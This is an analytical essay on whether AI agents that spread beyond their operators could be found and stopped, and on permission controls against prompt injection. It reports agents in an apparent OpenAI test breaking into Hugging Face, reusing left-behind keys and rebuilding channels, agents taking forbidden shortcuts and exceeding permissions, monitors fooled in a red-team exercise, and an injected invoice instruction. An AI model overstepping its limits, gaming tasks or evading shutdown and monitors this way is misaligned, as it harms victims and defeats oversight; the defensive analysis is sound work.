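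The incident is strong evidence that agents can break into other systems, but it provides no evidence that they can copy themselves there. Hugging Face was a live company with monitoring and a security team, unlike the undefended targets in Palisade Research's experiments, so O'Reilly's objection to those experiments is now somewhat weaker. But as far as the published accounts show, the agents controlled outside machines remotely while their model kept running on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI could therefore have ended the whole attack at any time by stopping its own test. Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and why nobody has charged OpenAI under the same law. The comparison is apt as a question about liability, but there is a large technical difference because the worm copied itself from machine to machine, which these agents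 did not do.

How often agents do such things against their operators' wishes depends on which agents one counts. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. In the controlled tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took forbidden shortcuts in about 5% of runs. Part of the difference comes from selection. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% ever used the board, and most of those were already looking for a way to cheat. The research model's training in persistence and teamwork must also have contributed.

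But the gap may also reflect the absence of other agents in those tests, which presented one temptation to a single agent. At Hugging Face, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that the attack worked. As in the laboratory, the agents were still trying to finish a task, and the published evidence does not show them trying to survive or to gain power for later use. Unlike the agents in the tests, they asked each other for help and mostly got it.

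The cases offer no direct evidence about the need to reach every copy, since there were no copies to reach. They do show that an operator can stop every agent and still have the problem come back. OpenAI replaced the compromised server on 6 July, which erased all the messages, but agents had built a new board by 8 July. The company notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board existed, so the habit may have survived in the weights after the messages were gone. On 19 July a different model regained control with keys that the July agents had left behind. Neither event involved self-replication. OpenAI itself had started the new agents, which continued what the old ones had been doing.

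The office assistant described at the start leaves forwarding rules and rented servers behind when somebody switches it off. These are harmless until another program finds a use for them, and counting only running copies leaves them out. Agents can read notes and understand what a stray key is for, so what one agent leaves behind is more useful to the next than what an ordinary computer virus leaves behind would be.

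The premise about speed remains almost untested. No agent is known to have produced another, which puts R, the number of new copies per copy, at zero. The attack grew because OpenAI kept launching agents and because those already running found the message board. Agents reopened access routes as defenders closed them, and Hugging Face won this race in two and a half days, helped by an unexplained shutdown on the agents' side. A defender could not count on such a shutdown if the agents had their own weights on scattered machines.

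## Could an agent that had spread be found and shut down?

How an agent has spread determines who can stop it and how quickly. It may control other machines remotely, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or it may set up copies of itself that either call a company's model or run on their own set of weights.

### Five places to stop an agent

The company that runs the model can stop an agent fastest. Once it knows which account the agent is using, it can refuse further requests within seconds, and every copy on that account stops at its next step. Finding the accounts takes longer. A harness sends the agent's instructions and memory with its requests, so if the copies share the same text, the company can search its other accounts for it. An agent could defeat a simple search by having each copy reword its instructions, and some customers' contracts forbid the company to store what they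 send. The company would then have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that never pauses for a person to reply, but many lawful agents behave that way too.

A cloud company can suspend a rented server within minutes, whichever model the agent on it uses. This is the quickest way to stop copies that run their own model weights on rented machines. But cloud companies don't normally look inside their customers' servers, so they depend on complaints or unusual patterns to spot such agents, such as a new account that rents many scarce chips. Chip makers can do less. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch and should not have one.

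Banks and card networks can block a card in seconds, but an agent running on a server paid for with that card may keep running for days or weeks, because many cloud companies bill after the fact. Some cryptocurrencies have an issuer that can freeze funds, but Bitcoin does not. Blocking payments also does not stop copies running on stolen machines.

Internet providers can block traffic to particular addresses, and domain registries can take over website names the agent uses. A block can cut off a remote agent from the machines it controls, or a copied harness from the model it relies on. But a copy that has its own weights keeps running behind the block and can still reach other machines on the same local network.

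Only the machines' owners can remove everything, including the backdoors and stolen keys that a stopped agent leaves behind. To do so, each owner has to learn of the infection, know how to fix it and care enough to act. The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from when the person acting knows the target.

| Who acts | Time needed | Agent controlling machines remotely | Copies that call a company's model | Copies with their own weights |
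|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Seconds | Stops it, if the provider runs its model | Stops those on the accounts it finds | No effect |
| Cloud company | Minutes | Stops it, if its harness is on a rented server | Stops those on rented servers | Stops those on rented servers |
| Payment services | Seconds to block, up to weeks to take effect | Starves it, if it pays its own way | Starves those that pay their own way | Starves those that rent |
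| Network operators | Minutes for one operator, days or weeks worldwide | Cuts off its commands | Cuts them off from the model | Slows further spread |
| Machine owners | Hours to years | Removes its access | Removes each copy | Removes each copy |

Copies with their own weights on stolen machines are the hardest to stop, since nothing in the first three rows applies to them. Only network operators and machine owners, who have had to deal with self-spreading malware for decades, can act against them.

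### Emotet and Conficker

Emotet began in 2014 as a program that stole bank logins, and its owners later used it to sell other criminals access to infected computers. On 27 January 2021, Europol announced that authorities in eight countries had taken over its several hundred command servers around the world. According to the US Department of Justice, Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers. Because those computers regularly checked the servers for updates, the police could send an update that cut the criminals off and made Emotet delete itself on 25 April, without officers having to touch the machines. But Emotet returned that November, when another criminal network began installing it again.

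The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw it exploited. By January 2009, the security company F-Secure estimated that it had infected nearly nine million computers. Each copy calculated a new list of 250 website names every day and checked those sites for instructions, so its makers needed to register only one of them. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, worked out the lists in advance and registered the names first. The makers then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred national domains, and the coalition persuaded registries to block those as well.

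The makers eventually abandoned the network, but Hadi Asghari and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. They compared countries and found that national centres that helped owners clean their computers had made no visible difference.

The number fell from nine million to one million in six years, so it halved about every 1.9 years. The two counts used different methods, so this is only a rough guide. If new infections were rare by then, the average copy lasted about 2.7 years. If people removed an agent that slowly, it could keep its numbers level if each copy made one new copy every 2.7 years, which would require very little skill.

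Defenders beat Emotet and Conficker by taking over the channel through which the makers gave orders, which mattered more than cleaning machines one at a time. Copies of an agent that call a company's model have a similar channel, and the company already owns it, whereas the police had to find and seize Emotet's servers. The company also learns from every request that a copy exists, much as the people who had registered Conficker's website names could detect infected computers when they connected. A copy with its own weights needs no orders, so it would still be able to decide what to do next if its communications were cut, while a Conficker program without instructions could do little except try to spread.

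### Where an adaptive agent would differ

Defenders could calculate Conficker's next move because the program followed a fixed rule. An agent can choose a new way to communicate when someone blocks the old one, as OpenAI's agents did when they built a new message board within two days of losing the first. It can also read security companies' published removal instructions and change whatever they tell people to look for. If a cloud company suspends its server, the agent can complain to the support desk, posing as a wronged customer. Police could arrest Emotet's operators, including two in Ukraine, but an agent that nobody launched has no operators.

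Other differences favour the defenders. Conficker was a small file that ran on almost any Windows computer, whereas a capable model can run on far fewer machines and is more conspicuous on each of them. An adaptive agent also uses computing power to think up new tactics, which makes it easier to notice than a program that stays idle.

An agent also reads text and may act on it, so defenders can try to influence it through what it reads, which they could not have done with Conficker. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed false stop orders planted by the researchers. Security teams could leave similar orders on machines where they expect a copy to arrive. This would work less well against Claude Fable 5, which almost always ignored the researchers' orders, and probably not at all against a model that someone had trained to ignore such messages.

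### How well agents could hide inside four companies

An agent should be easiest to find inside the company that built it, where staff can read its reasoning and the company owns every machine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied this case at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described in confidence how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

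METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both conclusions assume that the company is trying hard. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue, so for about three weeks the agents faced neither an active investigation nor a serious attempt to stop them. The July attack is therefore compatible with METR's conclusions. It also shows that a rogue deployment that couldn't withstand a serious shutdown effort can still last for weeks if the people responsible don't consider it urgent.

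METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating opponents than at engineering. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thinks that current models would find these monitors very hard to beat. This does not apply to a copy running on a stolen machine, where nobody is reading its reasoning.

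The companies had some influence over what the public learned. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the exercise without any announcement. Each company could also have non-public details removed. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it did not need the companies' approval to publish the industry-wide report.

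The assessment window closed on 16 March 2026. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Until METR or someone else repeats the assessment, the finding that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown applies only to the models assessed, which several companies have since replaced.

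### Drastic options for a worldwide spread

If every ordinary measure failed, a government might consider damaging the infrastructure the agent runs on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considered three options that might have global reach, leaving out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

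The most destructive is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which produces 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and may destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. One detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so reaching a tenth of it would take

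0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Other nuclear powers might mistake the nuclear detonations for an attack and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the electromagnetic pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. Vermeer examines three ways to attempt it.

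| Target | What the United States would have to do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The routing system, which networks use to find paths to each other | Control nearly all the largest backbone networks at once, most of them probably foreign | The AI might set up other routes through smaller or private networks |
| The naming system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | Shut down 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American | Other servers hold stored copies that would last about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses directly |
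| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disconnect the busiest of more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

He thinks the naming system may be the most practical target, but points out that names exist for people's convenience and that an AI may not need them. None of the three methods would remove the AI from the machines it had already reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

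An internet shutdown would be most effective against copies that call a company's model remotely, but the company could stop those copies itself with far less disruption. Copies with their own weights would lose contact with each other but keep running.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Others would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on scattered devices. But a hunter may need as much independence as the rogue AI to keep up with it, and people might then lose control of the hunter too. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, when somebody released a worm called Welchia to remove another worm, Blaster. Welchia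 deleted Blaster but also clogged networks with its own traffic.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably counter an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should coordinate their plans in advance and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. Gruetzemacher similarly says that cases where regaining control is impossible call for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack. Their views are not entirely independent, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

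The pessimism is partly due to Vermeer's assumptions. He assumes an AI that is already everywhere, can survive without human maintainers and is clever enough to get around most obstacles, and he allows the United States no time to consult anyone. Against an agent that had spread to a few thousand machines, defenders would have many better options, including most of those in the first table.

### Recognising an emergency

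Governments would also have to realise what they were dealing with. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour exercise four times, with participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council. The participants first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive.

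Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They said that current capabilities were insufficient and that, if a rogue AI was responsible, it had spread so far in the scenario that an effective response might be nearly impossible. The designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether such an agent could spread that far. It is more informative about the difficulty of identifying who was responsible, which also arose in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were responsible, even though neither company had a reason to suspect a foreign army.

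The participants asked for faster ways to analyse AI models and attacks, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They noted that AI companies have much of the necessary expertise, so the government would probably need their help.

RAND's July 2025 report on emergency preparedness found weaknesses in the steps that come before a shutdown, which are detecting an incident and deciding when to respond. Warning depends mainly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and users can modify open-weight models without being monitored. There is no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It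 also recommends that developers set escalation rules and practise them, and that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reports.

A clear threshold might have led OpenAI to stop its test after the June alert. The Institute for Security and Technology's five-level scale might help organisations set such a threshold, but its lower levels count incidents "in production", meaning in ordinary use. The July attack began during testing, so a company that applied the scale literally could have rated the attack too low.

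### Ten practices from three US agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the ten practices in five stages.

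| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Least-privilege access, single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and limits on ways for an agent to relaunch itself |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, and a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, harness, host machine and network, and placing "canaries", or decoys, that reveal an agent outside its limits |
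| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Attacking the monitors as a test, and keeping agents away from monitoring systems and logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserving weights, logs and reasoning records, and checking key facts with people and with unrelated models |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials and closing backdoors |
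| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuilding from verified files and confirming that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notifying everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and sharing timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then voluntarily reporting incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Sharing details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

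Several of these practices address problems that OpenAI had in July. Closing backdoors and revoking credentials would have stopped later agents from using the keys that earlier ones had left. Pausing similar agents might have caught the model version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means fixing an incident during training without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect next time.

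The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should pay special attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, so that an agent can't gain time by disabling the monitor.

But almost everything in the first seven practices happens on the operator's own machines. Once an agent has copied itself to other people's machines, the operator can warn the owners and send them records, but the owners have to do the rest. The practices also cover only "uninstructed" actions. If a criminal launches a spreading agent, or hijacks one with hidden instructions, the agencies do not count the result as an SI control incident, although the victims' machines would need the same cleaning.

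Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes the related objection that the guidance was not written for victims, because none of the organisations that agents reached in 2026 was training or testing an agent at the time. He adds that the monitoring practice leaves out identity records, such as which access token an agent used. Victims often have to rely on these records, so they need to keep them long enough to use them. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. In either case, a victim that deletes its logs after 30 days could no longer trace what the agent had done.

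The practices may still gain some force through the courts. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

### Giving agents identifiers

A company that spots an unfamiliar agent in its systems often can't tell whose it is. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that others can look up, much as individual aircraft can be identified. The record could show who is responsible for the agent, what incidents similar systems have been in and whom to contact to shut it down. Earlier that year, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and a different group of colleagues considered identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. They think identifiers are most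 worthwhile for agents that can do a lot, such as making payments or contacting people.

Identifiers could speed up several of the responses in the first table. Suppose the furniture shop registers its server agent, and every service the agent uses checks the registration. If the agent misbehaves, the shop can cancel one identifier without having to remember every credential the agent holds. A cloud company that finds an unknown program renting servers can contact the shop within minutes. OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected their two investigations sooner if the agents' requests had carried identifiers.

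An escaped agent would have good reason to drop its identifier or steal another, so the scheme helps with runaway agents only if services refuse or distrust unlabelled ones. Services would then have to distinguish agents from people. The office assistant that reset a password in its manager's name looked like an ordinary customer to the supplier. Asking every customer to prove that they are human would reduce lawful users' privacy, and checks based on selfies and identity cards will become easier to fool as image generators improve. Cloud companies and banks already verify many of their customers and could probably add a check for agents easily, but a copy running on its own weights on a stolen machine could avoid using either.

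## How permissions and action scopes are enforced

Identifying an agent does not limit what it can do, so a program that the agent can neither persuade nor rewrite should refuse requests for more access than the task requires. Most of the available methods come from ordinary computer security. Two ideas from the 1970s and 1980s explain what these methods are for and why they suit agents poorly.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

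In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles for computers that many people share. One was least privilege, which they applied to every user and every program. They also described two ways to record who may do what. An access control list is attached to a file and names the people who may use it. A capability is an "unforgeable ticket" that the system accepts as proof that its holder has access. Most of the keys and tokens that agents hold work like tickets, so someone who steals one can use the access it grants.

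The other idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write to that directory.

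The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and it had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was to have customers supply a capability for the output file, a token that grants access to it, instead of the file's name. Customers who had no right to the billing file could not supply a token for it.

Least privilege depends on knowing what a job needs before it starts, which is possible for a payroll program but often not for an agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever is in Alice's to-do email. Until the agent has read the email, nobody knows whether it needs to post to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the easy answer is to give it access to everything it might need.

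Agents also make the confused deputy problem worse. The compiler took only a file name from its customer, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Anyone who can send it an email can therefore try to give it orders, an attack known as prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds that an agent can be a confused deputy without violating any of its permissions. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company can leak the documents by doing both.

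The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) describes a survey in which only 8% of organisations that use agents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, while 53% said this happens occasionally or sometimes. The alliance, an industry body, partly blames the use of static controls on agents that work out their own steps. The figures show that overstepping is common but not how serious it is, because the survey's definition is broad enough to include an agent that emails a supplier when it should only have suggested one.

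### A separate identity, and credentials that expire

Microsoft advises firms to give each agent its own identity, with a written purpose and a named person who answers for it. Suppose the furniture shop gets a second agent to pay invoices and, because it is the quickest setup, lets it log in as the bookkeeper. The bank's records would then show the bookkeeper making every payment, and cancelling the agent's access would lock the bookkeeper out too. Microsoft also warns that sharing a secret among several agents makes cancelling access slow and incomplete.

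Existing login standards make limits on an agent's access awkward to enforce. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one online service use a person's account on another, assumes that a human is present to consent and that there is a single hand-over from one program to one service. Unmodified, the standard encourages developers to let the agent reuse its user's token or to give the agent a broad, permanent key.

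The alternative is a narrow credential that soon expires. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, recommends issuing a new credential for each task, limited to what that task requires and valid for 15 to 60 minutes. Conditions can restrict its use further, for example to the firm's own network. If a job occasionally needs more access, a separate workflow grants it for that one operation and then withdraws it.

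AWS also recommends a permission ceiling, which caps what an agent can do even if someone rewrites the agent's own policies. This matters because changing those policies is the obvious way for an agent to widen its access.

Short-lived credentials help most when keys are stolen or left behind. If the keys that OpenAI's agents left behind in July had expired within an hour, they would probably have been useless to the agents that found them. A network condition on the shop's key would also stop a copy of the agent from using it on somebody else's machine. Neither measure does much against an agent that is still running where it should be, because it can request a new credential whenever the old one expires.

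### Passing on only part of the access

Agents also hand work to other agents. The invoice agent might use a second one to read scanned documents, and that agent needs some access of its own. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delegation token that the user signs. It refers to two other tokens, which identify the user and the agent, and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A bank that receives a request can check all three tokens to learn that an agent sent it, whom the agent acts for, and what that person allowed.

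When one agent delegates to another, the permissions should shrink at each step, a rule that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls scope attenuation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, makes the rule mandatory. Muruaga gives it a mathematical form. A scope S consists of the resources R an agent may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform. If the delegating agent has scope S₁ and the receiving agent's role allows S₂, the receiving agent gets

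S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent can do only what both agents' scopes allow, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. Suppose an invoice agent may read the mailbox and make payments, and it delegates to a scanning agent whose role covers reading the mailbox and the archive. The scanning agent may then read only the mailbox.

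Budgets shrink in the same way. If the invoice agent may spend $10,000 a day and has already spent $7,000, no agent it delegates to can spend more than $3,000. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do cannot grow along such a chain, provided that the surrounding infrastructure, rather than the agents, determines each scope.

A copy that an agent started through this official route would have no more access than its parent, and a limit on the chain's length would stop the copying from continuing forever. But a copy that steals a credential is outside the chain, so nothing narrows the access it gains.

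Firms can't yet rely on this kind of delegation when they deal with each other. *AI Identity* reports that a NIST project and industry guidelines both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a firm loses access to controls as its agents begin to deal with other firms' agents. The shop, for example, can limit its own scanning agent but can't control what its timber merchant's agent may do.

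### Rules that a separate program checks

An agent's identity and credentials determine which systems it can enter, and finer rules determine what it may do there. In Progent, a program outside the model checks every tool call against a list of rules before the call runs. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, such as who may receive a message. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the program blocks any call that matches no rule.

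Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it. The model sees only the user's request and the available tools at this stage, and so has read nothing that an attacker could have planted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, the program accepts new rules P′ automatically only when

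A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this sort, does the checking. A change that would allow anything new needs approval. In the to-do example, adding permission to post on Slack needs approval, while narrowing it to one recipient does not. Only 6% of changes widened the rules in Shi and colleagues' tests, so a person would not have to approve very many.

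For a repetitive job such as paying invoices, people can write the rules themselves. In plain words, with invented amounts, the furniture shop's might be these:

- The agent may read the invoices mailbox, the open orders and the list of suppliers.
- It may pay a listed supplier, into the bank account on the list, if the invoice matches an open order and is for $2,000 or less. It may pay out at most $10,000 a day.
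- It must ask the finance manager before paying a larger sum, a supplier who is not on the list, or a new bank account.
- It may write to people inside the company.
- It may not change the list of suppliers, these rules or its own credentials.
- It may not do anything that these rules leave out.

Microsoft advises that every service that handles a request after the checking program should check the agent's permissions again, so the shop should also ask its bank to enforce the $10,000 limit. A fault in the checking program would then cost the shop no more than $10,000 a day.

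### Keeping data from changing the plan

Progent lets an agent read hostile text, then blocks the actions that text prompts it to attempt. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to stop the text from influencing the agent's plan at all. It splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts facts from the untrusted material but cannot use any tools.

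In the invoice case, the plan might be to find the new invoices, extract the supplier and amount from each, match them to orders, and pay. CaMeL fixes these steps before either model opens an invoice, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can supply a false amount but can't add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before a tool uses it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that this goes beyond what a sandbox can do, since a sandbox can permit or forbid email but can't distinguish a proper message from one that carries stolen data.

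Data-flow rules can block useful work, because that work often depends on untrusted data. *SPA* (2026), which develops the same approach for agents that continue from one request to the next, measured this effect. About 81% of plans started running with its data-flow rules off, compared with about 37% with them on. Most of the plans that failed under the rules did so because they fed something from an untrusted source into a tool that accepts only trusted input. Paying an invoice into the account printed on it would break such a rule, and it should, because much invoice fraud relies on a false account number. The shop's rules avoid the problem by taking the account number from the list of suppliers.

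*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a method that provides similar protection without two models, and its agents completed about as many tasks as CaMeL's. The method blocked every planted instruction in the paper's tests except one, which was arguably a scoring error. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes another design that hides sensitive data from the agent. When the agent handles an invoice, for example, a gateway keeps the document and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. The agent can plan with the reference number but can't use it to open the invoice. Only a separate program, the executor, can do that, and only for an action that the rules allow.

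### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

All of these checks depend on the agent acting through tools its operator has listed. An agent that can run its own code might reach the network directly, so the harness and everything it starts should also run in a sandbox. The sandbox can be a container, which shares the host computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own. A virtual machine gives the agent fewer ways to escape but uses more computing resources.

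The sandbox should connect to the internet only through a proxy, a program that passes on connections to approved addresses and blocks the rest. The invoice agent needs only four addresses: the mail server, the order database, the payment checker, and the company that runs its model. With only these approved, it could not download an open-weight model, rent a server, or send its own files to another machine. Limiting outgoing connections may be the most useful single control against an agent that spreads, because the agent needs a connection to send out even a 50-kilobyte harness.

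A list of approved services works only if those services can't pass things on to anyone or anything outside the list. OpenAI's agents got out in July through their software server, which had to be on the list for the agents to work at all. An operator therefore has to check what each approved service can connect to. The mail server on the shop's list can reach anyone, so the operator also has to enforce the rule against writing to people outside the company on that server.

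### Human approval and the "Rule of Two"

Some actions are too serious for a program to allow on its own. Saltzer and Schroeder had a word, "prescript", for a rule that brings in human judgment before somebody gets access. The designer of an agent has to decide which actions need it, since people who see too many requests start approving them unread. Muruaga uses a score with three parts, each between 0 and 1: how hard the action is to undo (ρ), how much it could affect (Bl), and how sensitive the data is (Se). The operator chooses the weights w and a threshold, and a person must approve any action that scores above the threshold:

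I = w₁ρ + w₂Bl + w₃Se.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, all invented for illustration. A routine payment to a known supplier might rate 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, for a score of 0.42, and would go through. A payment to an unknown account might rate 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, for a score of 0.72, and would wait for a person's approval. Somebody has to guess the ratings, so the formula is less exact than it looks, but it does make a firm treat similar actions alike.

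An approval offers little protection if the agent can change the request afterwards. Ma and Schmid's gateway therefore uses a secret key to compute a code from every detail that matters, including the recipient, the sender and the version of the document. The approval applies only to that code. Just before acting, the executor computes the code again from the request it has received, and changing even one digit of an account number gives a different result. Each approval also works only once.

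Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a quick way to see which agents need supervision. It lists three properties: the agent processes input that an outsider could have written, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Under the rule, until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session. If its job requires all three, it needs human supervision or another reliable check.

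The invoice agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' mail, sees the shop's accounts and pays out money. The rule is easy to remember and needs no special software, but it is coarse. An agent with only two can still do a lot of harm, for instance by reading a hostile web page and then deleting public files.

### Three requests from the invoice agent

**A permitted request.** The shop's timber merchant sends an invoice for $1,240. The agent reads it, finds a matching order and asks to pay. Its request contains the supplier's name, the order number and the amount, but not a bank account number. The checking program confirms that the order is open, the amounts match, $1,240 is below the limit, and the day's total stays under $10,000. It then takes the account number from the list of suppliers, and the payment goes out under a credential that expires within the hour.

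The next invoice contains a line of white-on-white text telling the agent to send the list of suppliers to an outside address "for verification". The agent obeys and tries to send the email. The only email rule allows messages to people inside the company, so the program refuses and records the attempt. Progent would tell the agent why and suggest that it try something else. That helps an honest agent continue processing the invoice, but it also shows a hostile agent exactly which rule blocked it. Ma and Schmid's executor gives only a general reason and a safe alternative, such as saving a draft.

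**An escalated request.** An upholsterer sends the shop a first invoice, for $860. The amount is small, but the upholsterer isn't on the list of suppliers, so the request goes to the finance manager, who sees the name, the account, the amount and the order. She phones the upholsterer on the number in the signed order, not the one on the invoice, and then approves the payment. If the agent swapped in a different account after that, the code would no longer match and the payment would fail. A stricter rule would refuse the request outright. In tests, another system, *aiAuthZ* (2026), blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

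The rules would not block a payment to a listed supplier who bills for an open order and never delivers, because the payment meets all their conditions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the access a task needs.

### How the systems perform in tests

The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. It measures how often the attacks succeed and how many of the users' tasks the agents still complete. Agent Security Bench (ASB) is similar but uses ten other settings.

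| System | Test | Attack success | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, by its developers | From 39.9% to 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent | ASB, by its developers | From 70.3% to 3.9% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent | AgentDojo, by a rival's developers, with two models | 11.5% and 5.4% with the defence | 78.2% and 82.1% with the defence |
| CaMeL | The same | 0.2% and 0.4% with the defence | 38.0% and 40.4% with the defence |
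| *SPA* | AgentDojo, by its developers | From at most 0.4% to 0% when its data-flow rules are on | From 53.0% to 29.0% |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo, by its developers | From 31.5% to 0.6% | From 70.1% to 60.8% |
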